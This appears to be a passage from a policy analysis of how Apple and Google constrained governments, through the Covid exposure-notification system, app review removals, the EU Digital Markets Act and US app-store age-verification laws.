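The oddest clause, 3(a)(iii), states that Google has "no role in determining the purposes" for which the app processes personal data, or the manner in which it does so. European data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data, and Google's terms assign that role to the health authority alone. Google can partly defend the statement, because it covers only what the app does, the terms forbid the authority to share users' personal data with Google, and banning some purposes is different from choosing one. But the same contract limits the app to a single purpose, sets a deadline for deleting keys and lists the permissions the app may not request. It is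 hard to see how Google could write those clauses and have no role in the manner of processing.

Clause 4(a) leaves open which country's law and courts would apply to a dispute with any government except the US federal government. A ministry that thought Google had wrongly cut it off would first have had to establish where it could sue.

Apple's rules were much the same as Google's. In a letter to American state attorneys general, Apple (2020) summarised three sections of the addendum to its developer contract. Apps could not demand personal data in return for notifications, use data for anything except the Covid response (3.1), or carry advertising (3.2). Section 3.5 forbade combining the app's data with another app's unless both Apple and the user agreed, so a ministry that wanted to move people over from an older app needed Apple's permission. Google required only the user's consent. iDrop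 News' *Health Organizations Will Have to Agree to These Strict Rules* adds that Apple, like Google, limited each country to one app and banned location data and quarantine enforcement.

To get access to the system, a health authority had to send both companies a letter on official letterhead, probably from its own head office or the office of a governor, president or prime minister, according to Linux Foundation Public Health's *Getting Started*. The companies' rules could also apply to people who had signed no agreement. Apple's *Exposure Notifications On-Device Venue Check-Ins* forbids venues from requiring people to check in with the app to enter a building or board public transport.

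No law required the companies to impose these conditions, but the attorneys general wanted Apple to be even stricter. They had asked it to verify that every tracing app had the backing of a public health body and to remove any that did not. Apple replied that its existing policy already achieved this.

### Limits in code and limits in contract

The operating system itself enforced some of these limits, and only the contract enforced the rest.

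| Limit | Enforced by | If an authority tried to get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access to the identifiers received from other phones | Code | The operating system would not release them |
| User's consent before keys leave the phone | Code | The phone would ask the user anyway |
| About six matching requests a day | Code | Further requests would fail, except from approved Android test accounts |
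| No location permission | Contract | A reviewer could see the request before approving the app |
| Uploads only after a positive test | Contract | The system would release the keys if the user consented |
| No reporting of matches to a central server | Contract | The app could do it unless a reviewer noticed |
| No quarantine enforcement | Contract | The companies would have to find out and withdraw access |
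| Deletion of keys after 30 days | Contract | The companies could not see the authority's server |

The limit that mattered most in the European dispute was written into the code. PEPP-PT's design required an infected user's phone to upload the identifiers it had received from other phones, but an app on Apple and Google's system could not read those identifiers. Renegotiating the contract would not have given the app access to them.

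The contractual limits depended on how closely the companies checked apps. Apple checked at least some. In May 2020 it rejected an update to an ordinary tracing app, endorsed by Daly City in California and Quezon City in the Philippines, because the update contained advertisements. It approved a version without them on the day it was submitted. A reviewer testing an app on a phone can easily spot advertisements but cannot tell how long a ministry keeps its keys.

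### Hoepman's objections and the designers' reply

Hoepman thinks the system made phones more dangerous. Apple and Google had moved contact tracing from an app, which people can delete, into the operating system of nearly every modern phone. Users could switch the function off but could not remove the code, which Hoepman calls "a dormant functionality for mass surveillance". The companies promised to disable the system region by region once it was no longer needed. In 2026 Apple's *Exposure Notification* page still has instructions for developers to request access, although that does not mean any country still uses the system.

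Hoepman also shows how an authority could rebuild much of a centralised system on top of a decentralised one. The operating system asks for a user's consent before her keys leave the phone, but not before it checks for matches. Her app could therefore report a match to the health authority at once, together with her name. An app could also test one patient's key at a time to find out which patient she had met. A government could place a Bluetooth beacon outside a journalist's office, declare the beacon "infected", and see whose phones reported a match. Only vetting by Apple and Google prevents such uses. Hoepman adds that the companies could have vetted ordinary Bluetooth apps just as strictly without building anything into the operating system.

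That last argument is weaker than the others. Vetting an ordinary centralised app would not reveal what the authority did with the contact lists on its server. Apple and Google's system never releases those lists, so even a dishonest app would mostly detect contacts with people whose keys it already had. The beacon attack is still possible, but at six requests a day it is better suited to tracking a few targets than a whole population.

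Hoepman also distrusts the companies themselves, which could secretly retrieve keys or generate them in a way that identified the user. They could, but anyone who uses a phone already has to trust the maker of its operating system. Hoepman notes that the operating system can read all of an app's memory, though the data may be harder to interpret.

DP-3T's designers defend the move into the operating system because only the operating system can keep Bluetooth running reliably in the background without draining the battery. It is also the only software that can change the phone's Bluetooth address whenever the identifier changes. Troncoso and colleagues argue that the best protection against surveillance is a server with nothing worth taking, since police and courts cannot make an authority hand over a list of contacts it never collected.

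They agree with Hoepman about control. In their view, Apple and Google restricted apps more than the technical integration required, and ended up deciding which tracing apps could exist and how they worked. They want governments to build up their own software expertise, and they want phones on which Apple and Google do not have sole control over how apps are delivered, updated and allowed to send notifications.

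## How governments responded, and what the apps achieved

When Apple and Google announced their system on 10 April 2020, several governments were already planning centralised apps. These governments could redesign their apps to fit the system, or keep their designs and accept that the apps would work badly on iPhones.

Germany dropped its centralised design before the end of April. Chatham House also lists Italy and Denmark among the countries that did so after Apple refused to lift its Bluetooth limit for centralised apps. Apple's refusal was probably not the only reason, because researchers and privacy campaigners were also arguing against central databases then. People familiar with the British app told Chatham House that the companies also lobbied politicians in several countries, sometimes just before a government planned to launch its own app.

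### The UK builds two apps

The UK built both kinds of app and tested them against each other. Gould (2025), who first led the project as head of the health service's technology unit, NHSX, describes it in *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould*. Oxford epidemiologists who had studied China's use of apps suggested the project, and work began in March 2020, a month before Apple and Google's announcement. NHSX lacked the engineers for the job, so it hired a consultancy, VMware Pivotal Labs.

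NHSX chose a centralised design because of the data it would produce. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *15 May 2025* (2025), the transcript of a day's hearing, Gould says that an anonymised map of contacts and infections would have revealed hot spots, shown the effect of each new restriction, and helped NHSX adjust the threshold for a warning.

Gould recalls that the UK asked Apple and Google to let its centralised app use their system. The government argued that British law provided clear standards and checks. The companies refused. They had said they were worried about how some countries might use health data, and an exemption for the UK would have left them deciding which other governments deserved one.

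On 4 May NHSX launched its app on the Isle of Wight, off England's south coast. The official evaluation, NHS Test and Trace's *NHS COVID-19 app* (2021), reports 56,231 downloads, about 40% of the island's population, although some people may have registered two phones or lived elsewhere. Of those asked, 84% rated their support for a national launch at four or five out of five. The trial examined how people used the app and did not measure its effect on the epidemic. Transmission on the island fell, but Gould thinks it is impossible to tell whether the app was the cause, since the islanders also knew they were taking part in a test.

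Two days into the trial, NHSX set up a team to build a second app on Apple and Google's system. By the end of May it had working prototypes of both. Buchan (2020), in *Coronavirus*, reported the results of the field tests:

| | NHSX app | Apple-Google system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts detected on iPhones | 4% | 99% |
| Contacts detected on Android phones | 75% | 99% |
| Judging distance | Better | Worse |

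The last row matters because an app that detects almost every phone but cannot tell one metre from four will send home many people who were never at risk. The government said in *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* (18 June 2020) that the Apple-Google system did not yet estimate distance as required and was not yet "a viable solution". PoliticsHome's *NHS coronavirus app to be scrapped after only detecting 4% of contacts* reported doubts about whether any British app would ever launch. Engineers could improve a distance estimate, but only Apple could lift the limit on iPhones. The government chose the companies' system and agreed to share NHSX's work on distance with them.

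Matt Hancock, the health secretary, made that decision on the advice of Gould and Simon Thompson, a former Apple executive who had just arrived to run the second app. Gould says that the decision was based on technical performance and that privacy was secondary. Thompson (2025) gives privacy more weight in *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson*, and he told the inquiry that over 70% of the Isle of Wight's participants had been concerned about being tracked. The evaluation found instead that over 70% wrongly believed that the app collected their location. Most people (57%) still rated their confidence in its data security at four or five out of five.

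Gould's account fits the test results better. But the NHSX app performed so badly on iPhones mainly because of Apple's rule, as Hancock said when he announced the switch, so "technical performance" is not a separate explanation.

In August 2020, members of the original team told Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, that they had solved the first app's technical problems. Thompson forwarded the message to his superior and continued working on the second app. He does not mention any test of the claim in his statement. If the claim was true, doing without Apple's help would have had smaller drawbacks than ministers believed.

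According to Chatham House, the first app had cost about £11.8 million by the time of the switch. Thompson reports that the second cost £12 million from July to October 2020 and was forecast to cost another £11 million over the rest of the financial year. The total is close to the National Audit Office figure of £35 million for 2020–21, cited by Gould.

The delay probably did more harm than the wasted work. Ministers had first planned a national launch for May, but the second app came out on 24 September. Apple's rule caused only part of the four-month delay, since Thompson's team also added features, translated the app and ran another trial in the London borough of Newham.

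The second app depended more on the companies' consent than the first had. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) report in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that Google, Apple and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, approved its design and data collection. Only the regulator had legal authority to judge how a public body handled personal data. Apple and Google also decided which phones were too old for the system, excluding iPhones older than the 6S, which came out in 2015. Thompson recalls that about 80% of smartphones in use could run the app.

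### Governments that kept their own design

France kept a centralised app without Apple's help. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, collected figures that allow a rough comparison with countries that used the Apple-Google system:

| Country | Design | Downloads (share of population) | Warnings sent (as a share of recorded cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
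| France | Centralised | 25 million (38%) | 200,037 (3%) |
| UK | Apple-Google | 21 million (31%) | 1,700,000 (30%) |
| Italy | Apple-Google | 12 million (20%) | 101,051 (2%) |
| Canada | Apple-Google | 7 million (17%) | 74,562 (5%) |

France had more downloads than the UK but sent about an eighth as many warnings. The French app may have missed many contacts because of Apple's Bluetooth limit on iPhones, but these figures do not establish that. Italy and Canada used the companies' system and also sent few warnings for the number of cases they had. The reporting periods differ, and an app's settings can matter as much as its design. When the British team lowered the threshold for a warning in October 2020, the number of warnings per patient nearly tripled. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people used the French app for contact tracing, because people also used it to carry their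 Covid certificates.

Australia launched its centralised app, COVIDSafe, on 26 April 2020. By 19 May, according to NHS Test and Trace, people had downloaded it 5.87 million times, equal to 23% of the population. Australia had a public health reason for keeping its design. In June, according to Chatham House, deputy chief medical officer Nick Coatsworth complained that the Apple-Google system "takes out the middle person", meaning the contact tracer. He credited contact tracers with keeping Australians safe. Unlike an automatic warning, a contact tracer can ask whether both people wore masks or sat on either side of a wall.

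It is hard to say how well COVIDSafe worked. Sun and colleagues looked for data on 47 official apps but found sources with direct access to it for only eight, and Australia's app was not one of them.

Sources disagree about whether Singapore switched to the Apple-Google system. Chatham House says it did, while others say it kept its own app, TraceTogether, and gave residents small Bluetooth tokens to carry. The second account fits better with Singapore's later announcement that its police could use contact-tracing data, since the Apple-Google system would have left the police little to use. If that account is right, Singapore got around Apple's restrictions by issuing its own hardware, which no other government in this comparison tried.

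Governments that adopted the companies' system also had complaints. Switzerland, Denmark and Latvia objected to Android's requirement that users turn on the phone's location setting. Health ministries that had promised not to track anyone had to explain why users needed to turn it on. Google later said it would drop the requirement for these apps in Android 11.

### The blocked update of April 2021

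The companies' terms caused a second dispute with the UK once the new app was running. Users in England and Wales could scan a poster when they entered a pub or shop, and the phone kept a private log of their visits. If the local authority later declared the place a virus hot spot, the app warned people who had been there. BBC News' *NHS Covid-19 app update blocked for breaking Apple and Google's rules* reports that this rarely happened, partly because many authorities were confused about what they were supposed to do.

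In April 2021, as lockdown eased, the Department of Health tried to automate the process. An update would have prompted users who tested positive to upload their logs. If enough infected people had visited the same pub on the same day, the app would have told the pub's other visitors to watch for symptoms or get a test.

Apple and Google refused to release the update and left the old version in their stores. Their terms barred these apps from sharing location data with a health authority. The department described its approach as "privacy-protecting", and uploads would have been voluntary, but the ban made no exception for users who consented. The BBC noted that an exception for England and Wales could have led other countries to ask for their own changes.

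Scotland had avoided the problem by releasing a separate app, Check In Scotland, in December 2020. England and Wales could have done the same, but would have had to persuade millions of people to install a second app, and it is unclear how hard that would have been. Kendall and colleagues found that check-ins rose quickly once some venues were legally required to collect visitors' details, and that the number of active users then climbed to 18 million. The same requirement might have brought many users to a separate app.

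The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, thought the update would harm privacy, but it was uneasy that Apple and Google had stopped it. Its director, Jim Killock, said the companies' power over the government "should make us concerned", as should the government's tendency to grab personal data (Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing*). The check-in system closed in February 2022, according to the *NHS COVID-19 app privacy notice*.

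### How many infections the apps prevented

Nobody can count infections that never happened, so researchers estimate them. The main studies of England and Wales, Washington State and Canada adapt the same model, which multiplies five numbers for each day:

cases averted = warnings × share of warned people who are infected × share of their onward infections that a warning comes early enough to prevent × how far they cut contact with others × length of the chain of infections each would have started

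| Place | Period | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England and Wales | September 2020 to September 2021 | 1 million (450,000–1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) |
| Washington State | March 2021 to February 2022 | 64,000 (35,000–92,000) | – |
| Six Canadian provinces | March to July 2021 | 6,284–10,894 | 57–101 |

Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, publish enough detail to show where such totals come from. During the Omicron wave, phones in the state displayed about 899,000 warnings. On average, 2.2% of the people warned were infected, 56% of them stayed at home, and the warning came early enough to prevent 53% of the infections they would have caused:

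899,000 × 0.022 × 0.56 × 0.53 ≈ 5,900 infections prevented directly

Each directly prevented infection would have started a chain of about seven cases, for a total of roughly 41,000 cases prevented. (The study calculates day by day, so multiplying averages only approximates its result.) In the earlier Delta wave, chains averaged 27 cases, so directly preventing fewer than 500 infections prevented about 12,500 cases in total.

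Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from preventing infections further along the chain of transmission, which is hard to verify. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overstate this effect, because a person who escapes one chain of infection can still catch the virus through another.

The published ranges do not capture this uncertainty. Washington's range comes from varying the share of people who stayed at home between 30% and 80%. Scaling 64,000 by those shares gives about 34,000 and 91,000, almost exactly the study's limits. The range for England and Wales likewise reflects how far people cut their risky contacts after a warning. The true uncertainty is wider in both cases, and the real figures could be higher as well as lower. Both studies miss infected people who never reported a test, and Kendall and colleagues leave out anyone who became more careful simply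 because they had the app.

Canada's estimate is the weakest. Its app collected so little data that Sun and colleagues could not measure how many of the people warned were infected, so they used figures of 5% and 6% from studies elsewhere. The results for Newfoundland and Labrador look doubtful. The province recorded 439 cases and 564 warnings. At 5% or 6%, only about 30 of the people warned would have been infected, yet the model credits the app with preventing another 172 to 298 cases. Sun and colleagues see the province as a sign of what wide adoption can achieve, but the result may owe more to the chains of transmission assumed in the model.

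The evidence for England and Wales is better because it does not rest on this model alone. Users who had recently received a warning usually had more than three times the odds of reporting a positive test compared with other users, so the app was finding people at risk. Kendall and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the app's first three months. Its model suggested that the app had cut cases by 13%. Its statistical comparison of local areas suggested 24%, though other differences between those areas may have inflated that figure.

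These researchers' affiliations include Zühlke, the engineering company that built the second app, and the UK Health Security Agency, which took over responsibility for it. One of them, Christophe Fraser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he had proposed the app and helped to design it. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, and the agency offers other researchers the data on request.

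The app in England and Wales therefore probably prevented hundreds of thousands of infections. But these studies all compare having an app with having none. No country ran a centralised app with full use of the iPhone's Bluetooth, so none of the studies could compare one with the Apple-Google design. The British field tests suggest that switching was the right decision once Apple had refused, but they don't show whether Apple's refusal led to fewer deaths or more.

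### Did the privacy rules help or hurt?

Two American legal scholars, Jane Bambauer and Brian Ray, argued in a December 2020 Lawfare article that Covid apps were terrible and need not have been. *Just Plain Dumb?* (Ray 2021) develops the case. Health authorities already ask patients where they have been and whom they met, and they have rules for protecting the answers. Apple and Google prevented apps from collecting the same information, so an app on their system could do little more than warn its user. It could not help a patient remember details for a human contact tracer, identify a place that needed cleaning, or show which communities it was failing to reach.

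Ray also thinks the sacrifice earned very little trust. By early 2021 fewer than half of American states had even proposed an app, and few people used the ones that existed. He would have preferred something like Safe Paths, a proposal to combine Bluetooth with location data under strict safeguards. If such an app would have stopped more infections, people died because of the companies' limits.

Thompson draws the opposite lesson from the British app, calling confidence in privacy "a critical foundation" of adoption. In Newham, his team found that people did not adopt the app because they had not heard of it, did not know about or believe in its privacy protections, or did not trust the government. Meyer also considers anonymity a significant reason people trusted apps on the companies' system.

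The download figures give little support to Thompson's view. The centralised app reached about 40% of the Isle of Wight's population, and the French one 38% of France's. The second British app, which was decentralised, reached 36% of adults in its first three weeks. The island comparison favours the centralised app, since every household there received a letter inviting them to take part, but a central database clearly did not deter most of these people. Privacy may have mattered more after the download. Even with the decentralised app, only around half of the users who reported a positive test agreed to let it warn their contacts. A centralised app would have asked them to upload a list of the phones they had been near, and more of them might have refused.

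Ray's argument also has a gap, because Apple and Google allowed apps to send some anonymous statistics to the health authority. These were enough for researchers to track how often warned users later tested positive. A decentralised app could therefore supply some of what NHSX had wanted from a central database, though not a record of who had met whom.

### Which governments the companies overrode

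The UK's switch in June 2020 meets all five conditions for de facto regulation, though lawfulness is the least certain. According to Thompson, the Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Gould on 5 June about unresolved concerns, including that the first app could not let users see the data held about them. But neither a court nor the regulator had ruled the design unlawful, and NHSX might have been able to fix the fault. The evidence for the other conditions is strong. Apple controlled Bluetooth on the iPhone, an app that missed 96% of iPhone contacts was no substitute, and the companies applied their rule to every government. The clearest evidence that the rule changed the outcome is the first app, which NHSX had built and tried out on the public and was preparing to release.

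| Government | What it wanted | What it did | Override? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, June 2020 | Centralised app | Switched | Yes |
| Germany, Italy, Denmark | Centralised app | Switched | Probably |
| England and Wales, April 2021 | Uploads of venue logs | Kept the old version | Yes, though a way round existed |
| France, Australia | Centralised app | Kept it | No |
| Singapore | Centralised app | Disputed | Only if it switched |
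| Switzerland, Latvia | No location setting on Android | Launched anyway and complained | No |

It is unclear what caused the change in Germany, Italy and Denmark. Domestic critics wanted the same change that Apple's rule encouraged, so each government may have given in to the critics, to Apple or to both.

The blocked update is harder to judge than the switch because Scotland had already shown that a substitute was possible. The Department of Health did not follow Scotland's example in April, which suggests that either a second app would have been expensive or the department saw little value in automatic venue alerts. The second explanation seems more likely because manual alerts were rarely used.

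France and Australia meet every condition except the last. Apple's limit made their apps worse, but they did not change their policy because of it. Missed contacts were their exit cost in the earlier model. France and the UK faced the same Apple rule in the same spring, so the rule alone cannot explain why only the UK gave way. The French government had spoken of a sovereign health system and seems to have valued one enough to accept a weaker app. British ministers also wanted central data, but they would not accept an app that barely worked on iPhones to get it.

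## App store rules and public law

Apple and Google blocked the English update of April 2021 through app review, which a ministry must pass like any other developer. Police forces, courts and parliaments also want the stores to act against third-party apps, and in the best-known disputes the companies have usually given in.

### How app review works

A developer uploads an app to Apple with a description, an age rating, a list of the data it collects and, if users have to log in, a test account. Software scans the upload, then a reviewer tries the app and checks it against Apple's App Review Guidelines. If the reviewer finds a problem, they reject the app and cite a guideline. The developer can fix the app and resubmit it, argue with the reviewer by message, or appeal to the App Review Board, which is also part of Apple. Google reviews apps for its Play Store in much the same way.

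Apple rejected about 1.7 million of 6.1 million app submissions in 2022, according to its transparency report. It also removed about 186,000 apps from the store. It received 18,412 appeals against removals and restored 616 apps, or about 3%. The rate may be low only because most of the removed apps were frauds, but nobody outside Apple hears these appeals. Apple removed 1,474 apps that year because governments demanded it, 1,435 of them in mainland China.

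Apple can remove an app from every country's store or from just one. People who already have the app keep it, but they stop getting updates, so it gradually becomes less secure and may fail on newer phones.

Apple's guidelines contain no general exception for public bodies. Official status helps a little, since Apple waives its $99 annual fee for eligible government bodies and expects healthcare apps to come from the organisation that provides the care. However, public bodies have no separate appeals process. Apple's standard contract also treats some governments differently from others in legal disputes. A Texas agency can rely on Texas law, but a German ministry that has not negotiated its own terms is subject to California law and courts.

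A ministry does have one advantage over a games company: its parliament can change the law that the store must obey.

### Removals under state pressure

Private developers made HKmap.live, Smart Voting and ICEBlock, so removing them did not override any government. The three cases show what a state can get an app store to do, and how a store's own rule can conceal a government's decision.

The app HKmap.live used reports from the public to show where police and protesters were during the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Apple first rejected it, then approved it in early October. Apple removed it within a week, after the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the company for carrying it. Apple, citing the Hong Kong police, said that people had used the app to ambush officers and that it broke Apple's guidelines and local law.

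No court had ordered the removal, and Google left the Android version in its store, so the law probably did not require it. Apple could have refused, but it had a lot to lose. Greater China supplied about 17% of its sales that year, and Chinese factories made most iPhones. Google's Play Store did not operate in mainland China.

The Russian state made its demands more explicitly. Alexei Navalny's Smart Voting app recommended the candidate in each district who had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A Moscow court had declared Navalny's organisations extremist in June 2021, and the communications regulator told Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Both companies kept the app available until 17 September, the first day of voting in the parliamentary election, and removed it after Russian officials had threatened to prosecute individual Google employees in Moscow.

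This was a delegated rule because the order came from Russia, which has legal authority over its own elections. That authority does not make the order just. The companies could have kept refusing, but their local staff might have gone to prison. Apple was probably less worried about revenue, since it stopped selling its products in Russia less than six months later, after the invasion of Ukraine.

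In April 2022, after the United States imposed full sanctions on Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, Apple and Google removed the bank's app from their stores. The American government had made the decision, and neither company could lawfully refuse.

ICEBlock is the hardest of these cases to classify. The app let people report sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers and had more than a million users. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that Apple remove it, and Apple did so the same day. Apple cited its guideline on objectionable content and said law enforcement had informed it that the app could endanger officers. Its reasoning about HKmap.live six years earlier was similar.

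Apple formally enforced its own rule, but the Justice Department chose the policy. Bondi had no court order, and Apple had a good legal argument for refusing, since the US Supreme Court had held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The consequences of refusing are unclear. Nobody has shown that Bondi threatened Apple, though the president could have raised tariffs on iPhones. ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued Bondi and other officials that December.

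### The TikTok law

Congress chose a statute instead of a phone call. In April 2024 it gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. After that date no company could distribute, update or host the app in the United States. The maximum penalty for a store was $5,000 for each user who got or kept access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users:

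170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, and Apple and Google removed TikTok the following evening. Congress had written the rule and left them to enforce it, under a penalty too large for any company to risk.

Donald Trump took office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Oracle, which hosted TikTok's American data, had already helped restore the service. Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores, because a president's order does not repeal a statute and a later administration could have sued them. If just a million people had downloaded or updated TikTok during the pause, the companies could have owed $5 billion.

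Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores on 13 February 2025, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had written to reassure them. In letters published that July, her department told the companies that they had broken no law and gave up any claims against them. The companies were distributing an app that an act of Congress required them to drop, and had followed the executive branch, which could take them to court. ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

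### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Removing an app affects a store's business very little, but complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) affects it much more because the law changes how the store makes money. The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses can hardly avoid using to reach customers. The European Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper for the App Store, iOS and the Safari browser in September 2023.

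Apple challenged this, arguing that its stores for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions were five separate services and that only the iPhone's was large enough to count. The EU's General Court rejected that argument on 8 July 2026 because all five connect developers with users (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Apple's actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper*, 2026). The court did not rule on Apple's other complaint, that the DMA's duty to open Apple's devices to competitors is unlawful. It held that Apple could not raise the point in a case about designation.

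Article 5(4) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to let developers tell customers, free of charge, about cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple restricted such messages, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined it €500 million ($570 million). MacRumors' *Apple Hit With €500M Fine as EU Enforces Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that this fine and one for Meta on the same day were the first under the law.

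The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Apple's turnover was $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, so the fine came to 0.15% of turnover, or about 13 hours of sales. The Commission could also have charged Apple up to 5% of its average daily turnover for continued non-compliance, which is roughly $54 million a day, or almost $20 billion a year.

It charged nothing, although Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* argues that Apple had still not complied. The Coalition for App Fairness' *DMA Health Check* (2026) makes the same complaint, having found that Apple still showed users a discouraging warning when they followed a link out of an app and had repackaged its commission as several fees totaling up to 20%. The coalition represents developers who want to pay Apple lower fees, but anyone with an iPhone could check its claim about the warning.

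**The compromise of August 2026.** On 18 August Apple (2026) announced a single set of EU terms, in force from 1 October, which it said had resolved its disagreements with the Commission. Under these terms Apple's standard share of a €10 digital purchase is:

| How the customer buys | Apple's share |
| --- | --- |
| Apple's own payment system | €2.60 |
| Another payment system inside the app | €2.00 |
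| A link from the app to a website | €1.50 |
| An app from outside the App Store | €0.50 |

Small businesses pay less on some of these charges. The Commission welcomed the changes and said it would monitor them, according to Euronext. Wolters Kluwer is much more critical, because Apple still charges 15% for links that the law says should be free, with few exceptions, and its charge for its own payment system rose from about 20% to 26%. Apple and the Commission also negotiated in private, so there is no reasoned decision that a developer could challenge in court.

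If Wolters Kluwer reads Article 5(4) correctly, the EU partly gave up a lawful policy because Apple would not accept it, which comes close to an override. But the Commission may sincerely believe that the exceptions cover a 15% fee. It also had powers it chose not to use, perhaps partly because it feared American retaliation. Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In that case, the difficulty of compelling Apple depended on the US government as well as on Apple.

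The DMA requires Apple to make certain functions work with competitors' products but does not require Apple to launch them, so Apple can comply by keeping a new feature out of Europe. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 and brought it to European iPhones in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. In September 2025, Apple listed further delays, including live translation through AirPods earphones and a function that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac (Apple, 2025). Fortune (2025) explains that the translation feature would have had to work with other brands' earphones too. Apple said it needed time to keep the conversations private, and released the feature in the EU that December.

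The largest gap opened in June 2026, when Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that that year's software for iPhones and iPads in the EU would not include its new AI assistant, Siri AI. The assistant would still come to Macs and Apple's headset, whose operating systems the DMA designation does not cover. Apple had offered to build an intermediary that would let other companies' assistants reach the same functions safely. It also proposed to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. The Next Web reports that the Commission rejected both proposals.

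Apple's concern is plausible, because an assistant that can read messages and operate apps would be dangerous if misused. But Apple also benefits if Europeans blame the DMA for features their phones lack, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each motive influences the company.

**What the DMA changes for public bodies.** A ministry with a free app pays Apple no commission, so app review matters more to the ministry than fees do. Wolters Kluwer reports that Apple will stop applying notarisation, its baseline security check, to rival app stores in the EU, but will keep a check on apps downloaded from websites. A European ministry may therefore be able to distribute an iPhone app through a rival store without Apple's approval. This would not have helped France's contact-tracing app in 2020, because the obstacle was in the operating system, not the store. The DMA's duty to open operating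 system functions to other developers might have helped, but France needed an answer within weeks, and disputes under the DMA have taken months or years.

### Laws that make the stores check ages

Several American states have tried to use app stores' control over downloads to enforce their own policies. Under the Texas App Store Accountability Act, a store must place each new account holder in one of four age bands, with dividing lines at the ages of 13, 16 and 18. A minor's account has to be linked to a guardian, whose approval the minor needs for downloads and purchases (Stanciuc, 2026, *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*). The store passes the age band and the guardian's consent to the app's developer, who must then manage what the child can do.

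| State | In force | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | Since June 2026 | An appeals court lifted the order that had blocked the law |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | The industry sued in October 2026 |
| Utah | Mostly from 6 May 2027 | The industry dropped its suit in April 2026 |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | The governor signed a one-year delay |

California's law, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is less strict. It relies on the age that a parent or user enters when setting up a device and does not require parental consent for downloads.

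The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that includes Apple and Google, challenged the Texas law on free speech grounds before it took effect. In December 2025, a judge in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the law in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*. The judge applied strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

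The Fifth Circuit appeals court disagreed in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), an order of 4 June that lets Texas enforce the law during the appeal. The court reasoned that an app store mostly proposes commercial transactions, even when an app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. It therefore applied a looser test, under which Texas has to show only a reasonable fit between its methods and the aim of protecting children. The court added that the district judge had probably gone too far by blocking the law for everyone instead of just the plaintiffs.

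On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August, when the judges discussed whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall. Swift (2026) thought the judges might send the case back to the district court (*US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*). The Texas law is in force, but no court has issued a final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

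In its suit against Alabama, CCIA (2026) argues that nobody has to show identification to enter a bookstore, yet adults as well as teenagers would have to prove their age before downloading a news app or a prayer book. The objection to burdening adults is serious, since a store cannot identify children without checking everyone. The Fifth Circuit gave it little weight. The court called the burden on stores and developers minimal because Texas requires only "commercially reasonable" checks, but that does not address the burden on users.

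Utah avoided such a ruling when legislators removed the state's power to enforce its law and left enforcement to private lawsuits (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). Because the attorney general could no longer harm the industry, CCIA had no standing to sue him and withdrew its case. Apple and Google may be unable to challenge the law in court until a family sues them.

The legislatures chose this policy with some corporate backing. Everett's *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (2026) reports that Meta supported the Alabama law from the start. Meta would gain if the stores had to do the age checks. Apple and Google fought the bill, but it passed unanimously. In Texas, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, tried to persuade the governor to veto the law. MacRumors' *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas* (2026) reports that the governor signed it anyway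 and that Apple began applying it on 4 June. Apple could refuse only by leaving Texas or going to court. Its trade group won in court at first, but Apple complied after the appeals court let Texas enforce the law.

The companies still influence how the checks work. To limit the data developers collect, Apple built a tool that gives them an age range instead of a birth date. Alabama's law lets stores use commercially available methods or a system that follows the attorney general's rules. But the attorney general is taking public comments on what those rules should contain until 8 January, a week after the law takes effect, so Apple and Google will probably start with methods they choose themselves.

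These laws can also bind public bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) describes their exceptions as very narrow. Texas's parental consent rule exempts certain apps for emergency services and college entrance tests. If the Texas health department offered an ordinary vaccination app, a 17-year-old would apparently need a parent's approval to download it. Apple would be enforcing the rule on a public agency, but this would not count as de facto regulation because the state legislature made the rule.

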